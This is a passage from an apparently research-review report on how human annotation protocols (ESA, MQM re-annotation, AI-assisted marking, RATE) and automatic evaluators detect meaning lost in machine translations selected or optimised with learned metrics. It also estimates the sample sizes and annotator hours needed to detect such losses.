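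Both conditions are useful because an annotator may give a low score without marking any errors, as often happened with Egyptian Arabic in 2025, and a long segment with one serious error may still score above 85. In a related task, WMT (2026) converts the errors that automatic systems predict into scores by subtracting 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. Under that scheme, a segment whose only error is a lost qualifier marked as major would score 90, so the score alone would not exclude it.

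But if the annotator overlooks the missing "almost", marks no errors and gives the smooth translation 95, that translation meets both conditions. An automatic system that correctly flags the omission would lose credit.

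## Dropping error categories and adding a second look

Kocmi and colleagues left error categories out of ESA to make annotation cheaper than MQM. Researchers at Google tried to make MQM more thorough by having annotators revise existing error marks. A third approach pursues both aims by having a model mark the errors first and a person correct its marks. Metric-gamed output is hard to evaluate with any of the three, because the errors that matter most are the ones a metric has missed.

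### What ESA saves

Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on English–German output from WMT 2023. They took 207 segments, averaging 18 words, each translated by 12 machine systems and a human. Two groups of annotators used ESA and a third used MQM. The researchers compared all three groups' annotations with the MQM annotations WMT had already collected. Their 28 annotators were all native German speakers.

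| | ESA, first run | ESA, second run | New MQM run | WMT's MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 8 bilingual speakers | 10 translators | 10 experienced MQM annotators | WMT's professionals |
| Marked errors per segment | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 3.37 |
| Share marked as major | 37% | 32% | 33% | 33% |
| Kendall correlation with WMT's MQM, by segment | 0.227 | 0.250 | 0.189 | |

The annotators' median times averaged 34 seconds per segment for ESA and 49 for MQM. The MQM experts also earned twice the hourly wage, so on these figures a segment costs nearly three times as much to annotate with MQM. Annotation times vary between campaigns. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 22 seconds per segment for ESA, while annotators using plain ESA on English–Japanese paragraphs for Zouhar and colleagues needed 151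 seconds.

ESA, the cheaper protocol, ranked systems as well as the new MQM run did. Each put 74 of 78 system pairs in the same order as WMT's MQM annotators had. Direct assessment did worse, placing the human translation in the second group of systems, although WMT's MQM annotators had ranked it clearly first. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that direct assessment is more sensitive to fluency and style problems, which made up 60% of the errors marked in the human translation.

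The results for finding errors are less reassuring. WMT's annotators marked more than six times as many errors as the new MQM group, a gap the researchers attribute mainly to the different annotators. ESA therefore matched an MQM run that had found few errors. ESA's marks covered only 29% of the errors in WMT's data, and the new MQM run's marks covered 32%.

In the attention checks, where random words replaced part of a translation, ESA annotators gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time, compared with 78% for MQM. But they marked the damaged passage in only 56% of cases, compared with 76% for MQM. Some ESA annotators evidently noticed the problem and lowered the score without marking the passage, which doesn't harm a ranking but leaves no record of what was wrong.

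Agreement was generally higher with ESA than with MQM, but not on every measure. The two ESA groups' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.28 for the two MQM groups, which had used different software and seen the translations in a different order. When annotators repeated their own work two months later, ESA had the higher Pearson correlation (0.40 against 0.19) but the lower Kendall correlation (0.15 against 0.21).

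### Without an accuracy category

ESA can still show that a metric has overrated a system. At WMT 2024, the COMET-optimised Tower-v2 had an AutoRank of 1.0 for English–Spanish, well ahead of the runner-up at 1.9. Under ESA, it scored 88.9 and tied for fifth to ninth place, while the best machine system scored 93.4. The scores don't distinguish between points Tower-v2 lost for changing the meaning and points it lost for awkward Spanish.

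Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that ESA doesn't break errors down by type, but they don't consider this a real shortcoming because they designed it for evaluation, not diagnosis. Detecting metric gaming can require both. In Google's 2024 study, selection by MetricX slightly improved the total score for English–Malayalam but made accuracy worse, which only the error categories revealed. An ESA score could also have improved, without showing the loss of accuracy.

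Researchers also can't assume that a drop in the score means lost meaning. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025) proves mathematically that accuracy and naturalness trade off against each other, so a single number can't fully describe a system. The paper uses this trade-off to explain why tuning a system for an accuracy metric such as BLEU first makes its translations more natural and then, if developers overdo it, much less natural. It recommends plotting systems with accuracy on one axis and naturalness on the other.

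ESA keeps some information about meaning. Under its guidelines, major errors change the meaning significantly or make the text hard to understand, while minor errors involve style, grammar or word choice. Researchers could therefore count major errors as a rough measure of lost meaning. In the WMT 2020 re-evaluation, however, English–German annotators rated only about a quarter of accuracy errors as major, so the count would miss the rest. Annotators can mark omissions directly with the "missing" tag, but they seldom agree on where to use it.

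Another option is to classify the marked errors afterwards, as Kocmi and colleagues suggest. For a comparison between selected and greedy translations, a second annotator would need to read only the marks on which the two versions differ. This provides much of what MQM offers with less annotation work, but the second annotator can't classify errors that the first penalised without marking.

MQM's categories are also less reliable than they look in a table of subscores. When the MQM annotators repeated their work, they marked an overlapping error in 29% of cases and gave it the same category in 19% of cases, so about a third of the errors they found again changed category. Of the errors that both MQM groups marked, about half got different categories. A single "accuracy" label from one annotator is therefore weak evidence. Over hundreds of segments, however, random changes of category should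 affect the greedy and selected versions about equally, so a difference in accuracy can still be detectable.

Dropping the categories also limits how the data can be used to train future metrics. Shayegh and colleagues trained an experimental metric, AdequacyX, to predict only the penalty for errors of meaning. They used only MQM data because direct assessment scores don't separate adequacy from fluency. ESA scores have the same limitation, and developers would have to classify ESA's error marks before training such a metric on them.

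### Revising an existing set of marks

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Parker Riley and five colleagues at Google kept the error categories and added a second look at each translation. They gave professional translators a document with errors already marked, and the translators could delete marks, change them or add new ones. The translations were news texts from WMT 2023, with 247 Chinese–English segments in 16 versions and 100 English–German segments in 13.

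Three people first annotated each document independently. One of them, chosen at random, then revised their own marks, and the other two revised each other's. Two of the three also revised marks from two automatic systems: GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to list errors, and a version of Gemini 1.0 Pro trained on earlier MQM data. The annotators did not know where the marks came from. The table shows what they did, as a percentage of the marks they started with.

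| Source of the first marks | Language pair | Deleted | Changed | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same annotator | Chinese–English | 10.9 | 7.8 | 81.3 | 30.1 |
| Same annotator | English–German | 10.2 | 6.4 | 83.4 | 41.0 |
| Colleague | Chinese–English | 25.3 | 12.8 | 61.9 | 59.2 |
| Colleague | English–German | 20.9 | 11.7 | 67.3 | 54.6 |
| Automatic system | Chinese–English | 28.7 | 23.3 | 48.0 | 173.8 |
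| Automatic system | English–German | 24.9 | 27.6 | 47.5 | 202.1 |

Annotators revising their own work still added about three marks for each one they deleted in Chinese–English, and four in English–German. Riley's team concludes that the main benefit of a second look is finding errors missed the first time. When a colleague did the revision, the result had about a third more marks than the first pass. Linguists had more time in the English–Russian re-annotation by Popov and colleagues, and its results also suggest that ordinary annotation leaves many errors unmarked.

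An added mark could itself be a mistake, so the researchers checked whether revision increased agreement between annotators. They compared two annotators' marks before and after both sets were revised. Character-level F1 for the marked passages rose from 0.31 to 0.36 in Chinese–English and from 0.32 to 0.39 in English–German. Some of this increase could be chance, since two people who mark more text will overlap more often. Chance overlap can't so easily explain why annotators also agreed more often on whether one translation was better than, worse than or equal to another. That agreement rose from 0.53 to 0.57 in Chinese–English and from 0.57 to 0.66 in English–German.

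The study provides limited evidence about lost meaning for two reasons. It doesn't break down the added errors by category, so they may be mostly minor style problems. It also doesn't compare revision with pooling the marks of two people who worked independently. Pooling would also catch errors that only one of them saw, and neither person's marks could influence the other's.

Riley's team tested one form of influence by planting false marks on correct words in one document per language pair, each labelled as a major error. Annotators left 13% of them unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. A few annotators accounted for much of this. The median annotator kept 9% and 14% respectively, but one English–German annotator kept 79%. The study doesn't include the opposite test, deleting a genuine mark to see whether the annotator finds the error anyway, which would be more relevant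 to metric gaming.

### Letting a model mark first

Revising a colleague's marks takes two people's time, so automatic marks are an attractive substitute. In the Google study, automatic marks saved annotators 12% of their time in Chinese–English and 2% in English–German. Annotators also agreed somewhat more with colleagues who had revised their own marks. Agreement on which translation was better rose from 0.60 to 0.63 in English–German but hardly changed in Chinese–English.

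Starting from automatic marks did not lead annotators to find more errors in total. People working from scratch had marked 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems. Totals calculated from the percentages in the table suggest that annotators who started from automatic marks finished with about 90% as many errors as people working alone in Chinese–English, and about the same number in English–German. A colleague's marks gave the second annotator a much better start than automatic marks did.

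*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) applied the idea to ESA, using the same English–German segments as the original ESA experiment. GPT-4, prompted with GEMBA's instructions, marked the errors. Professional translators corrected the marks and then chose the score themselves. The study had 21 translators, and two groups annotated the data independently.

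| Measure | ESA | AI-assisted ESA |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per segment | 58 | 52 |
| Seconds per marked error | 71 | 31 |
| Marked errors per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Agreement between annotators | 0.376 | 0.533 |
| Agreement with oneself two months later | 0.222 | 0.486 |
| Damaged version scored lower | 86% | 76% |
| Damaged passage marked | 56% | 71% |

The agreement figures are Spearman correlations, which compare the order of the scores. The time per marked error fell by more than half, but this is weak evidence of how quickly people find errors, because GPT-4 had already supplied 1.51 marks per segment. The time per segment fell by about 10%.

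Higher agreement is also hard to interpret when all the annotators start from the same marks. A comparison with WMT's MQM scores is more convincing, because people produced those scores without seeing GPT-4's marks. For individual segments, AI-assisted ESA scores correlated better with the MQM scores than unassisted ESA scores did, so the assistance probably improved the scores on this ordinary mix of WMT systems.

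### How far annotators relied on the model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. In one of several tests for this bias, Zouhar and colleagues found that annotators edited the marks as often at the end of the task as at the beginning, so they did not gradually stop checking.

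The attention checks tested whether annotators could find errors that GPT-4 had not marked. The researchers inserted random words into translations, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never", and left them out of GPT-4's marks. Annotators with AI assistance marked 71% of the damaged passages, more than unassisted annotators did. They also became more wary, accepting 73% of the model's marks in the document after the check, compared with 84% in the document before it. But they were less likely than unassisted annotators to score the damaged version below the original.

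These results show that people kept reading the unmarked text, but not how carefully they read it. A reader can spot a squirrel in a sentence about a meeting without looking at the source, so someone skimming for obvious errors would find it and still accept the word "unanimously".

The segments in which GPT-4 marked no errors are more informative. They made up 24% of the total, and annotators left 88% of them unmarked. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model misses few errors, but annotators who trusted the absence of marks would have produced the same figure. The Google study gives a reason to doubt their interpretation. One of its two automatic systems was the same GPT-4-based method, and its more experienced MQM annotators added about twice as many errors as the two systems had marked.

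Experiments on other tasks suggest that people correct fewer errors when correction takes more effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checking an AI system's readings of emissions tables corrected fewer of the wrong ones when they had to supply the right answer for every reading they rejected. People with less favourable attitudes to AI were more accurate, and bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. An annotator who finds an unmarked error in a translation has a similar reason to leave it, since adding a mark takes work and accepting the segment without marks takes none.

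### When the marker shares the metric's blind spot

When translations have been selected to game a metric, the errors that the marking model misses may no longer be random. Selection favours translations whose errors the metric misses. If the marking model misses the same errors, it will leave those passages unmarked, and the annotator will be least likely to check them.

The tools used to pre-mark errors can overlap closely with the reward a system was trained on. xCOMET and GEMBA are both popular for marking errors automatically, and the reward for Shy-hunyuan-MT combined a version of xCOMET with GEMBA's instructions. Pre-marking is also easy to set up, since the annotation tool described in *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) and used for WMT's 2026 campaign offers it as a standard option. Zouhar and Kocmi built the tool to make human evaluation more common, after finding that 55 of 82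 recent papers on translation models reported none.

Shared blind spots can bias the comparison as well as hide errors. Suppose selection drops an important qualifier in 10 of 100 segments, and each omission should lower the segment's score by 30 points. If annotators notice six of the ten, they measure an average loss of 1.8 points. If clean-looking segments make them less attentive and they notice only three, the measured loss falls to 0.9. Suppose the model also marks stiff wording in 45 of the greedy translations, and annotators take off 2 points for each mark. The greedy average then falls by 0.9, which cancels the measured loss. These numbers are invented, but average scores in the AI-assisted study did fall by 5 points, and the researchers think the marks may have drawn attention to faults.

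The same study contains a hint of such bias. Both GEMBA and AI-assisted ESA ranked GPT-4's translations first, and GPT-4 also marked the errors. Zouhar and colleagues suggest using different models for translating and marking, and advise against using AI-assisted ESA to judge metrics. Using a different model only partly solves the problem, because learned metrics from different developers often make the same mistakes.

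Their proposal for saving more money would be even riskier for this purpose. They found that skipping the segments GPT-4 marks as error-free would cut the budget by almost a quarter and change the order of only one pair of systems. But in metric-gamed output, those segments could contain the errors the evaluation is meant to find, and no person would read them.

None of these studies tests pre-marking specifically on metric-optimised output. The Google study and the AI-assisted ESA study both used ordinary WMT 2023 entries and did not separately analyse any that had used a metric for selection or training. A direct test would have annotators compare greedy and selected translations from one system, with and without marks from a model related to the selection metric. If annotators found a smaller accuracy loss in the selected translations when they saw the marks, they would be inheriting the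 metric's blind spot.

Having annotators make their own judgements before they see a language model's answers would avoid much of the risk. Annotators worked in this order in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled what texts reveal about their speakers. Their labels were usually right, but for most categories they missed many cases, often around half, and the model caught some of these. Almaghout and colleagues see a similar role for language models in translation, flagging inconsistencies in human annotations. They also found that the models agree especially poorly with people on minor errors and on translations in the wrong language variety. An annotator who has already marked the missing "almost" can keep that mark even if the model then flags nothing.

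## Professional linguists without time pressure: the English–Russian re-annotation

Dropping categories and pre-marking errors both aim to save annotators' time. Popov and colleagues instead gave English–Russian translations from WMT 2024 to professional translators without time pressure. These translators marked seven times as many errors as WMT's annotators had. One of the systems, Unbabel-Tower70B, had selected its translations with learned metrics, so the new annotations are also a small test of whether slower, more expert judging exposes metric gaming.

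### The RATE protocol

The translators used a new protocol called RATE (Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation). They highlighted each error, chose a category and a severity from 1 to 5, and explained it in a comment. They then gave each segment two scores from 0 to 100, one for accuracy and one for fluency.

RATE has four categories for semantic errors: mistranslation, undertranslation (a detail or nuance is lost), overtranslation (the translation is more specific than the source) and omission. Omission has its own category because readers of a translation can't tell that something is missing. Annotators can highlight the missing words in the source, which records more than ESA's "missing" tag does. The non-semantic categories include grammar, fluency, style and names, so a wrong name doesn't count as a semantic error, although learned metrics are known to handle names poorly.

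Severities 4 and 5 are for errors that distort the meaning or mislead the reader, 2 and 3 are for problems such as awkward phrasing, and 1 is for debatable points. Researchers can turn these marks into two totals:

RATE Score = sum of all severities

MQM-style score = 5 × errors of severity 4 or 5 + 1 × errors of severity 2 or 3

The choice of total score affects how much a loss of meaning counts. Suppose one translation drops "almost", an omission of severity 4, while another keeps it but has two awkward phrases of severity 2. Both have a RATE Score of 4, but their MQM-style scores are 5 and 2. Popov and colleagues intended this difference because they consider MQM and ESA biased towards accuracy. For detecting lost meaning, the separate accuracy score and the categories are more useful than the RATE Score.

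Annotators might not agree on a severity of 4 for the missing "almost". The instructions include an example translation that reduces "much more" to "more", with a note that this doesn't change the meaning significantly.

### Three annotations of the same translations

The sample had 497 segments of news, fiction, social media posts and transcribed speech, averaging roughly 35 words. Each segment had eight translations, one by a human and seven by machine systems. Thirteen translators did the RATE annotation, after passing an interview and an editing test that required fact-checking. A separate in-house group annotated the same translations with ESA.

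| | WMT's ESA | In-house ESA | RATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 7 from Toloka's paid expert crowd | Native Russian speakers with advanced English | 13 selected professional translators |
| Median time per translation | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
| Marked errors per translation | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors per translation | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Groups of systems told apart by 0–100 score | 2 | 6 | 7 |
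| Groups told apart by MQM-style score | 4 | 5 | 8 |

The 34-second figure seems to come from the original English–German ESA experiment. For English–Russian in 2024, Kocmi and colleagues report an average of 23 seconds. At the RATE translators' median pace, judging all eight versions of a segment would take about 50 minutes.

The RATE translators took two and a half times as long as the in-house group and earned twice the hourly wage, but marked almost the same number of major errors. Nearly all the extra errors they marked were minor. But the two groups did not necessarily find the same major errors, and the in-house group had its own examples of what counted as major.

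The last two rows of the table count the groups of systems that statistical tests could separate. With WMT's scores, seven of the eight versions fell into one group. The exception was evidently Llama3-70B, which came 13th of 14 in WMT's official ranking. Among the other seven, the gap between the highest and lowest average score was 4.9 points in WMT's data, 8.0 in the in-house data and 9.6 with RATE. WMT also had fewer judgements, about 370 per system across its whole English–Russian campaign.

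More groups do not necessarily mean a more accurate ranking. RATE's MQM-style score put Claude 3.5 and the human translation in different groups, with average penalties of 9.27 and 9.38, a difference of one minor error in every nine segments. As with side-by-side ranking, a shared preference among annotators could make such a difference significant. Using three in-house annotators per segment instead of one made the scores more stable, but the number of groups stayed at six.

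### Did the people or the protocol matter more?

Popov and colleagues suggest that the choice of annotators may matter more than the protocol. Their main evidence is that the in-house group marked five times as many errors as WMT's annotators, although both used ESA.

But the two groups worked under different conditions. The in-house annotators had extra guidelines with English–Russian examples, saw all eight translations at once and took much longer. They were not clearly better qualified. They did not need a degree or translation experience, and WMT's annotators were also bilingual native speakers, chosen for their good record on the platform. WMT's annotators were not simply inattentive, since across the languages that used ESA in 2024, 96% of deliberately damaged segments in the final data scored lower than the originals.

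A follow-up experiment separates some of these factors. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) used 600 English–Russian translations from WMT 2024 and 2025, two for each source segment. They favoured segments on which the systems' translations differed. Three experts annotated every translation with RATE. "Assessors", who had advanced English but were not required to have translation training, also annotated every translation with RATE, once while seeing both translations of a segment and once while seeing only one.

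The researchers compared each group's marks with those of two experts and averaged the results. The experts' own row uses the third expert's marks. Recall is the share of the reference expert's marks that the other annotator also made, and precision is the share of the other annotator's marks that the reference expert also made. Two marks matched if they overlapped by at least one character. All figures are percentages.

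| Annotators | Protocol and display | Recall | Precision | Recall of major errors | Agreement on the better translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | RATE, two translations | 46.8 | 44.3 | 65.3 | 75.3 |
| Assessors | RATE, two translations | 39.3 | 47.1 | 55.7 | 68.0 |
| Assessors | RATE, one translation | 31.8 | 46.4 | 49.8 | 65.0 |
| WMT's annotators | ESA | 12.3 | 61.9 | 26.6 | 42.7 |

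In this experiment, showing assessors two translations instead of one raised recall by 7.5 percentage points, as much as replacing them with experts did. The difference between experts and assessors may partly reflect the extra time experts took, a median of 14 minutes per segment compared with 5 for assessors.

The largest gap, 19.5 points, is between WMT's annotators and assessors who saw one translation. The people, instructions, time and protocol all differ, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of them. Nobody has had the same annotators use both ESA and RATE on these texts. Popov and colleagues acknowledge this and say they couldn't afford such a test.

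Seeing two translations helped here, but in the contrastive ESA experiment, annotators marked fewer errors when they saw three outputs. However, that experiment had no expert marks for comparison.

### How often experts find the same errors

Even when experts had plenty of time, a second expert marked, on average, only 47% of the passages that the first had marked.

If every mark were a real error and the experts found errors independently, each would be finding slightly less than half of them. They marked about 5.3 errors per translation, so the true number would be about 12. The source segments averaged 377 characters, or around 60 words, so there would be one error every five words, which seems too many for mostly strong systems. More plausibly, a good share of the marks were matters of taste, especially as 57% of all marks were for fluency.

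Experts agreed more on major errors, which depend less on taste. Still, when one expert marked a major error, another marked an error in the same place only 65% of the time, and gave it a severity of at least 3 only 54% of the time. An evaluation with one expert per segment can therefore miss many serious errors. Subtle ones may be missed even more often, because the calculation includes only errors that at least one expert noticed.

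WMT's annotators had the highest precision, probably because they marked mainly obvious errors. Still, when *Beyond Prompts* counted individual marks, an expert confirmed only 62% of theirs, compared with the 90% overlap in the original re-annotation. The samples and matching rules differ, but the gap suggests that segments without WMT marks, which counted as fully covered, raised the earlier figure considerably.

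These results provide almost no information about omissions, because two experts together marked an average of only 0.01 per translation, or about six in the whole sample. They may have recorded most lost details as undertranslations, which were much more common at 0.61 per translation.

The original re-annotation has more omissions, 0.17 per translation. Surprisingly, the number of omissions in a segment had a Kendall correlation of only −0.02 with its accuracy score, compared with −0.62 for mistranslations. Rarity doesn't seem to explain this, since undertranslations were slightly rarer and had a correlation of −0.21. The translators didn't regard omissions as trivial either, giving them an average severity of 3.58. The correlation may be weak because omissions often occurred in otherwise accurate translations. Whatever the reason, a separate accuracy score might not reveal that a system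 has started to drop more words, so researchers would need to count the omission marks directly.

### What happened to Unbabel-Tower70B

Unbabel-Tower70B is the largest version of Tower-v2, the COMET-optimised system that led AutoRank at WMT 2024. Unbabel's summary of its entry describes "quality-aware decoding strategies" that select translations using several quality signals, but doesn't name the signals.

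Kocmi and colleagues report that the system used MBR decoding with COMET, and they attribute its lead in AutoRank to using the same metric for selection and evaluation. This explanation is slightly imprecise, because AutoRank in 2024 combined MetricX with CometKiwi, which is closely related to COMET but not the same metric.

The table below is ordered by accuracy. AutoRank, where 1 is best, covers the full WMT test set, while the other columns use the re-annotated segments.

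| Version | AutoRank | WMT's ESA score | RATE accuracy | RATE fluency | RATE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubformer | 1.9 | 90.5 | 83.7 | 84.1 | 83.9 |
| Claude 3.5 | 2.0 | 88.5 | 82.4 | 78.8 | 80.6 |
| Human translation | | 89.1 | 80.8 | 87.1 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4 | 2.3 | 85.7 | 78.1 | 74.8 | 76.5 |
| Unbabel-Tower70B | 1.0 | 89.4 | 76.1 | 81.1 | 78.6 |
| Yandex | 1.9 | 86.8 | 73.9 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
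| ONLINE-G | 2.2 | 85.6 | 71.5 | 77.3 | 74.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 3.1 | 78.2 | 71.4 | 69.0 | 70.2 |

Unbabel-Tower70B was second on WMT's ESA score, fourth on the RATE average and fifth on accuracy. The fall from second to fourth means little, because WMT's scores could not separate the top seven versions. The system was already fourth in WMT's official ranking, which uses more data and gives each type of text equal weight. WMT's quick ESA evaluation had therefore already shown that the system should not have ranked first in AutoRank.

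The translators rated three machine systems as more accurate than Unbabel-Tower70B, including GPT-4, which was far behind it in AutoRank. GPT-4 also had a lower RATE average than Unbabel-Tower70B because its Russian was less fluent, so a single score would have hidden its advantage in accuracy.

Unbabel-Tower70B scored five points higher for fluency than for accuracy, as one might expect of metric-gamed output. But the gap was larger for the human translation, ONLINE-G and Yandex's system, and Yandex's description of its system doesn't mention selecting translations with a metric. The three general-purpose language models, Claude 3.5, GPT-4 and Llama3-70B, scored higher for accuracy than for fluency. Unbabel-Tower70B's gap may therefore reflect how specialised translation systems are trained rather than how Unbabel selected its output.

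Popov and colleagues did not have Unbabel-Tower70B's greedy translations annotated, so their data can't show whether selection made the output less accurate. The case supports the narrower conclusion that AutoRank overrated the system, including its accuracy, relative to its competitors.

Most of the researchers work at Yandex, whose system was among those judged. The system came fifth on both WMT's ESA score and the RATE average, so the new protocol didn't improve its rank.

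### Automatic evaluators compared with experts

If experts miss so many of the errors that other experts mark, a good automatic evaluator might match them. In the follow-up experiment, even xCOMET-XXL found 18% of the errors the experts had marked, while WMT's annotators found 12%. However, xCOMET-XXL's marks were less precise, at 36% compared with 62% for the annotators.

*Beyond Prompts* introduces much stronger evaluators, called ORBIT. The simpler version gives a language model short RATE instructions and two annotated examples that cover most error categories and severities. Several experts had agreed on the annotations in these examples, and their agreement mattered more than the number of examples. In the stronger version, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro annotate each translation separately, and Claude then merges their reports.

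| Measure (%) | One expert | ORBIT with GPT-5.4 | ORBIT with three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 46.8 | 51.5 | 60.3 |
| Precision | 44.3 | 46.2 | 45.8 |
| Recall of major errors | 65.3 | 74.7 | 82.0 |
| Agreement on the better translation, by error marks | 75.3 | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| Agreement on the more accurate translation, by score | 67.3 | 65.0 | 67.7 |

The three-model version found more of the experts' errors than another expert did, with similar precision. The researchers put its cost at roughly a twentieth of expert annotation, but their detailed figures suggest a larger saving. Annotating 10,000 translations costs about $1,720 with ORBIT and $48,920 with one expert.

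The claim that ORBIT matches experts depends partly on how researchers count a match. The models tended to mark longer passages, which makes an overlap of one character more likely. Under a stricter rule that gives credit in proportion to the overlap, precision fell by 5.7 points for experts but by 14 to 20 points for three single-model versions of ORBIT. ORBIT was also worse than an expert at using error marks to decide which of two translations was better.

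The researchers developed ORBIT on the same 600 translations, which may inflate its results, but they also tested it on other language pairs. On MQM data, the three-model version agreed with the reference annotations better than a second human annotator did, with an F1 of 0.40 against 0.36 for English–German and 0.50 against 0.43 for Chinese–English. On sparser ESA data, it beat the second annotator for Czech–German but did worse for English–Italian and slightly worse for English–Chinese.

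None of this shows how well ORBIT handles metric-gamed output. The sample included 53 translations by Unbabel-Tower70B and 33 by a Hunyuan system, but the researchers don't report separate results for them. Good average recall could hide errors that the language models and the selection metric both miss.

A smaller experiment used ORBIT to help experts instead of replacing them. Experts annotated 600 other translations on their own, then revised their work after seeing the three-model version's report. The errors they marked rose from an average of 5.60 to 7.04 per translation, and the average accuracy score fell from 76.6 to 72.3. Major errors rose from 1.00 to 1.11, so most of the added marks were for minor errors. Nobody checked whether the added marks were correct.

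## What it costs to detect a small loss of meaning

Even with both the greedy and the selected translations from one system, researchers may need to annotate thousands of segments to distinguish a small loss of meaning from ordinary variation in scores.

### The sample size for a paired comparison

Suppose annotators score the greedy and the selected translation of each of *n* segments, and researchers subtract one score from the other. If these differences have a standard deviation of *s*, their average has a standard error of *s* ÷ √*n*. The average is significant at the 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of this, known as 80% power, the true difference *d* must be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.8 in total. Squaring 2.8 gives the constant in the formula:

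n ≈ 7.84 × s² ÷ d²

If *s* is 4 MQM points, 400 segments are enough to detect a difference of about 0.56 points. In Google's 2024 study, the accuracy penalty rose by an average of 0.18 points with MetricX. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 3,870 segments, and the study's 2,400 segments would give about a 60% chance of detecting it. The rise in Chinese–English was much larger, at 0.85 points, and detecting it would take about 175 segments.

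The value of 4 is an assumption, but it can be roughly checked against the significance levels that Kovacs and colleagues report. Selection with MetricX-QE raised the total penalty by 0.25 points, with a p-value between 0.001 and 0.01. If their test pooled all 2,400 segments, *s* was between about 3.7 and 4.8. The same calculation gives 3.6 to 4.6 for MetricX in Chinese–English and 1.9 to 2.6 for one ensemble in English–Hindi, so a similar comparison in English–Hindi would need about a third as many segments. These estimates are for total penalties, and *s* may differ for accuracy alone.

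Most of this variation is unrelated to the loss researchers are looking for. Suppose selection drops a qualifier in 36 of every 1,000 segments, each omission carries a 5-point penalty, and the two versions otherwise score the same. Then *d* is 0.18 and *s* is only 0.93, so about 210 segments are enough. Real comparisons need far more because the versions also differ in style, grammar and other errors, and because annotators mark inconsistently. Counting only the relevant type of error removes some of this noise if annotators can identify it reliably.

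Missed errors increase the required sample. In the English–Russian experiment, a second expert marked only 65% of the major errors the first had marked. If annotators notice 65% of a true loss of 0.18 points and *s* stays the same, the required sample grows by a factor of 2.4, to about 9,200 segments. In practice, *s* also changes with the annotators and the protocol, since people who mark fewer errors produce smaller score differences in general. Changing the scale alone doesn't affect the required sample, because the formula depends only on the ratio of *s* to *d*.

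The next table converts the two sample sizes into annotator hours, counting two translations per segment.

| Protocol and text | Time per translation | Hours for 400 segments | Hours for 3,870 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESA, English–German | 34 seconds | 8 | 73 |
| MQM, English–German | 49 seconds | 11 | 105 |
| ESA, English–Italian at WMT25 | 101 seconds | 22 | 217 |
| In-house ESA, English–Russian | 2.46 minutes | 33 | 317 |
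| RATE, English–Russian | 6.31 minutes | 84 | 814 |

The rows show the cost of annotating a fixed number of segments, not the cost of reaching the same sensitivity. Segments also differ in length, with 18 words each in the first two rows and around 100 in the third. Some of the times are medians, which probably understate the total because a few segments take very long. RATE costs nearly eight times as much as MQM here, but if its annotators notice a loss twice as large with the same *s*, they need only a quarter as many segments.

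### What typical budgets can detect

Many evaluations are too small to detect the differences they are meant to measure. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, examined 4,004 comparisons between pairs of systems at Microsoft, each with about 600 direct assessment ratings per system. For most language pairs, the smallest observed difference above which 95% of comparisons were significant was between 2 and 4 points out of 100. In nine of the ten most frequently tested language pairs, the median difference between systems was smaller than the threshold for that pair.

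Even these thresholds understate how large a true difference must be to be detected reliably. By chance, a true difference of 3 points will be measured as less than 3 about half the time, and may then not reach significance.

The effect of lost qualifiers on a system's average score could easily fall below such a threshold. If a system drops a qualifier in one of every 20 segments, and each omission lowers that segment's score by 30 points, the average falls by 1.5 points. On other data, Wei and colleagues found that individual ratings had a standard deviation of 26 to 29 points. If the standard deviation is 27 and each system is rated on different segments, detecting a 1.5-point fall with 80% power would take about 5,100 ratings per system.

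To reduce the number of ratings needed, they propose testing the results at three points during annotation. Researchers stop early if the difference is already significant, using a threshold of 0.0221 instead of 0.05 because repeated testing creates more chances for a false alarm. They also stop if the p-value is above 0.5, since the comparison is then unlikely to become significant. In simulations, this achieved the same average power with 990 ratings per comparison as a fixed design did with 1,200. Part of the saving comes from abandoning comparisons where the difference looks small, so the second rule is a poor choice for researchers looking for a small loss of meaning.

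Human evaluations of summaries also tend to use too few items to detect small differences. Liu and colleagues found that recent evaluations typically used 50 to 100 items. When two systems differed by 1 to 2 points on ROUGE-1 recall, the share of the reference's words that a summary contains, 100 items gave about a 20% chance of finding a significant difference, and 500 items gave about a 50% chance.

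### Assigning translations to raters

Rating both systems on the same segments can greatly reduce the number of segments needed to detect a difference between them. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compares this paired design with one that treats the two systems' scores as independent. On three MQM datasets from WMT 2022, the unpaired design increased the variance of the estimated difference by 128% to 181% on average, which would raise the 3,870 segments in the example to roughly 8,800 to 10,900 per system. On two direct assessment datasets from 2023, the increase was only 16% to 18%, possibly because noise in individual ratings outweighed the differences in segment difficulty that pairing cancels out.

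Who rates which translations matters too. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested several ways of organising MQM annotation. They collected three professional ratings of each translation by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems on the WMT 2022 test sets, then simulated smaller studies by sampling from these ratings. They calculated how often a second study preserved the order of every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first.

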